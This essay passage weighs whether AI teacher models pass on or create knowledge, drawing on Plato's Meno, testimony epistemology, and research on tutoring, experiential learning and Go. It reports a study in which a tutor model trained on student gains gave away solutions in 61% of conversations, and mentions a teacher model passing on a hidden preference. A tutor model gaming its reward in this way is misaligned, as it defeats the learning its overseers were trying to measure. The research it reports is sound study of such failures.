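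Plato's dialogue *Meno* has a harder case. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, which would give 16 square feet instead of eight, and then three, which would give nine. Once the boy admits that he doesn't know, Socrates draws a large square made of four of the original ones, with a diagonal across each. The diagonals form a tilted square that contains half of every small one, or eight square feet. The boy agrees that the diagonal is the side they wanted. Socrates claims that he only asked questions, and concludes that the boy was recollecting what his soul already knew.

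Socrates' questions gave away much of the answer. He drew the diagonals, and a boy who agreed with everything would have reached the same conclusion. It is similarly hard to tell whether training adds abilities or brings out latent ones, because a correct answer doesn't show how much the pupil contributed. Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that the boy will have knowledge only after answering the same questions many times and in many forms.

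Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use a test that would suit the boy. They train a tutor model to help a student model through a mathematics problem in conversation. They then hide everything the tutor wrote, leave the student its own words, and give it a similar problem with different numbers or a different story. If the student's success rate is $p_{pre}$ before the conversation and a higher $p_{post}$ after it, the tutor's basic reward is

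$$\frac{p_{post}-p_{pre}}{1-p_{pre}}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, because the student has gained half of what it could. An equivalent test for the boy would be to remove Socrates' drawing and ask him to double a three-foot square. If he used its diagonal as the side of the new square, he would have learned a method.

Hiding the tutor's words did not stop it from giving away solutions. A tutor trained on the reward alone did so in 61% of conversations, and its students gained as much as those of a tutor trained not to. The student's results therefore can't show whether a teacher helped the student find the answer or supplied it. Macina and colleagues had to add a rule that a tutor gets no reward if it gives away the solution or says anything false. With the full method, their largest tutor asked students to justify their steps more than twice as often as before, although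 the reward didn't cover this. It also no longer reduced its help gradually, probably because each conversation covered only one problem. The student's parameters never changed, so whatever it learned lasted only as long as the conversation.

### Whether a teacher has to know what it passes on

Socrates knew the theorem before he asked about it, but a language model may produce correct statements without believing them, if it has beliefs at all. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a speaker can pass on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists as a central question whether testimony can generate knowledge or merely transmit it. On the transmission view, a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it.

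The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately from good books. Stella doesn't know that the theory is true, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils do seem to come to know it from her lessons. Lackey argues that gaining knowledge from a speaker depends on the reliability of the speaker's statements rather than on the speaker's beliefs.

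Carter and Nickel explain in *On Testimony and Transmission* that critics have replied that the case doesn't refute the transmission view. The biologists behind Stella's books knew the theory, so she may only have passed on their knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a revised view, in which only the first speaker in a chain must have the knowledge and must have gained it from a source other than testimony. Lackey, Peter Graham, and Carter and Nickel have argued against this version too.

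These philosophers were discussing people, so applying their views to models is an extrapolation. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article is in much the same position as Stella. It can pass on the article's facts whether or not it believes them, as long as it doesn't distort them the way the model that rewrote the intercooler page did. The revised transmission view would allow this, because the people who wrote the article knew the facts.

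A model's new proof can't be explained this way, because no one knew the result before. But readers don't have to take the author's word for a proof, since they or a program can check each step. A student can likewise test a winning strategy by playing it. The teacher's knowledge matters most for bare facts, such as the date of a battle, which the student can't check from the text alone. Unless someone has established the date, the student can be right only by luck. GPT-4 could override some of its weak teacher's mistakes only because it had other knowledge to draw on.

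The owl experiments are close to the reverse of Lackey's case. Stella says what she doesn't believe and keeps her own belief out of the lesson, whereas the owl-preferring teacher passes on a preference it never states. The student acquires that preference without accepting anyone's word, so the theory of testimony doesn't cover it.

### Human teaching at one remove

If Stella is only a link between biologists and pupils, perhaps a teacher model is only a link between its students and the people who wrote its training data. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the best case for something like this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, where they compare large models to writing, libraries and markets, which let people use what others have found out. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and loses most of the detail. Similarly, someone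 who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, distillation passes a summary of human writing from one system to another.

The argument builds on the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik's distinction between imitation and innovation. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), by Gopnik and two colleagues, contrasts models with children, who imitate but also find new uses for everyday tools. Farrell and colleagues add that without innovation "there would be no point to imitation". Somebody has to make a discovery before anyone can copy it. People can make discoveries because they act on the world and revise their ideas when the evidence goes against them, whereas large models, Farrell and colleagues argue, generate text without any conception of truth.

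That description fits a model trained to predict text better than it fits one trained on the results of its own attempts. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems which try to find things out for themselves were very far from human abilities, though not impossible in principle. Reinforcement learning with a proof checker or a program's tests already gives a model something other than human opinion to learn from. Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless restated the view in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They could be right about that even if the models innovate, since a system can discover a strategy without having motives of its own.

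Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, leave more room for discovery. They define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from one another. Machines can now add to it, pass it on and influence which parts survive. The researchers argue that language models mainly reproduce human culture, but that programs like AlphaGo can produce "culturally alien" strategies. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which no human teacher could have passed on as good play. AlphaGo estimated that a person would play it only once in 10,000 times.

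Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect learning from experience to become dominant. They argue that useful human data is running out and that an improving student will soon outgrow any fixed method of making synthetic data. An agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain nature by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newton's laws. Unless it made predictions and tested them, either agent would remain an "echo chamber" of what people already believed. They therefore want rewards to depend on the consequences of an agent's actions. A recipe assistant, for example, should learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

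This is a strong argument against relying on imitation alone, but people remain part of the process. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. People also created the formal language and chose mathematics as the subject. The diner who reports on the cake is a person too. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but much of that experience is of people.

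Whether machine teaching is human teaching passed on indirectly therefore depends on the part of the lesson. An encyclopedia's editors supplied the facts in a rewritten version, and paid experts supply the worked solutions they write. AlphaGo Zero's strategies came from play, under rules that people invented. A language model trained on a self-taught program's games, like Molfetta and colleagues' student, may learn from moves that no person has ever considered.

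People can also learn from AI systems. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional Go players' decisions hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Some players copied the program, but others began to play moves unlike those of either AlphaGo or earlier players. Such gains don't always last. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, people imitated a better but unintuitive solution that an AI system had found, but later learners dropped it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of people can preserve a machine's strategy, but only if, among other conditions, they can learn it, teach it to one another, and see that it works better than their own.
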